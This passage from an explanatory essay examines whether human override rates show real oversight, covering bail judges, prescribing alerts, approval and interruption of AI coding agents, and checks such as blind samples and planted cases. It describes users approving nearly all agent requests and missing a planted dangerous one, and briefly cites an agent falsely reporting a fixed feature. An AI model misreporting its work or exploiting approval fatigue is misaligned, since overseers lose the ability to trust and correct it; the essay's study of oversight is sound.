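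These results depend on extending the line correctly and on judges aiming only to prevent missed hearings and new arrests. The law in that city allowed no other aim, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. The override rate may be more informative in other settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires.

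Pressure on judges can change the override rate too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct changed little.

The way advice is presented also matters. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) stresses that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Changing the software's display could therefore reduce overrides without improving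 its predictions.

### Alerts that doctors usually ignore

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drug interactions, and hospitals have recorded overrides of these warnings for decades. Most of the alerts follow fixed rules, so they are much simpler than current AI. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked at harm from drugs reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

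Even when most overrides are justified, a very high override rate can hide dangerous mistakes. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, where doctors overrode 92.9%. Clinicians reviewed the patients' records and found only 28 alerts relevant. The doctors had good reason to override 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones. These counts are rough because the reviewers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether doctors had responded appropriately.

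The study also shows that software logs can miss overrides. An earlier study at the hospital used only logs and put the override rate at 61.9%. When Park and colleagues read the medical records, they found that doctors often cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same drug again. They counted a reorder within 48 hours as an override. The two studies' rates also differed because the later study concentrated on frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had changed its alert database.

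### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Many AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, ask for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rejection rate has fallen from 7% to 3%, and the possible causes are much the same as for the hospital.

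Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. A plan may deserve more thought than a routine command, and users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

The approval rate also leaves out many actions nobody reviewed. About half of active command-line users have created a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

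To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic planted one in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that repeated approvals make people less attentive. OpenAI also describes users approving commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue or a lack of expertise.

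An approval rate is a poor measure of how well a user catches rare dangers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each reject 3% of the harmless requests. If one also rejects every dangerous request and the other approves them all, their approval rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

People can also oversee an agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

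Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. That fits the figures, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone has caught a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early. The data don't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

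Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that interventions fell because the AI improved, although staff may also have become better at giving instructions. *SWE-Together* (2026) likewise found that more capable coding agents needed fewer corrections, but its users were simulated and couldn't interrupt an agent while it worked.

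Some disagreements appear only after a user has approved an action, so an approval log would not record them. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studies real coding sessions, distinguishes between corrections, rejections, interruptions and reports of failure. In one example, an agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken.

### How to check what the rate means

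A *blind sample* measures initial disagreement. On a random selection of scans, radiologists answer before seeing the AI's answer, then make the final decision as usual, so the patient still benefits from both. With 300 scans, a disagreement rate of 15% has a 95% interval of 11% to 20%, and a rate of 5% has one of 3% to 8%. A sample of that size could therefore show whether the radiologists had probably stopped checking.

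The hospital should take its first blind sample before introducing the AI, because afterwards it may be too late to learn how its staff judged cases without it. If the hospital has no such sample, radiologists who have never used the AI can read the same scans as the staff. If the two groups' readings differ, the AI may have shaped the staff's judgement, though differences in training could also explain this. The hospital also needs to check some cases where the staff and the AI agreed against a reference standard, since a blind sample can't reveal errors that everyone makes.

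*Planted cases* measure whether people catch errors during ordinary work. In the hospital example, radiologists would catch about 37 of 50 planted errors in January and about 12 if they had stopped checking, a difference too large to be chance. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because absurd errors are easy to spot. The hospital should also plant cases where the AI is right, or staff may learn to reject anything that looks like a test. Too many planted errors could make people unusually alert. The test must be harmless, as in Anthropic's experiment, where approving the dangerous request never ran the command.

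*Time per case* is easy to record but harder to interpret. Radiologists who start spending much less time on the same type of scan may be checking less, or may have become more skilled. Spending longer doesn't prove independent judgement either, since the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took more time and still moved towards them.

Breaking down override rates by reviewer and type of case can reveal differences that an average hides. If ten radiologists read the same number of scans, nine with override rates of 2% and one with a rate of 22%, the overall rate is 4%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found a similar concentration among doctors who received alerts about drugs and kidney function. The 40 prescribers, out of 584, who received more than 20 alerts each accounted for almost half of all alerts and overrode 90.5% of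 the alerts they received. The others had an average override rate of 70%. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, so the prescribers who received the most alerts were an obvious place to look for problems.

A reviewer's high or low override rate is only a reason to look more closely, because reviewers may see different cases. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency-department alert depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were. Comparing reviewers on the same planted cases avoids this problem.

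The hospital should *repeat these measurements after every model update* and record which version produced each answer. Suppose an update removes 60 of an AI's 100 known errors but adds 10 new ones. The AI now makes half as many errors, but radiologists have no experience with the new ones and may still distrust it where it has improved. Lee recommends measuring whether people's skill at working with an AI carries over to a new version. The hospital could run both versions on the fixed test set to see where their answers differ, and plant some of the new errors among the next month's scans.
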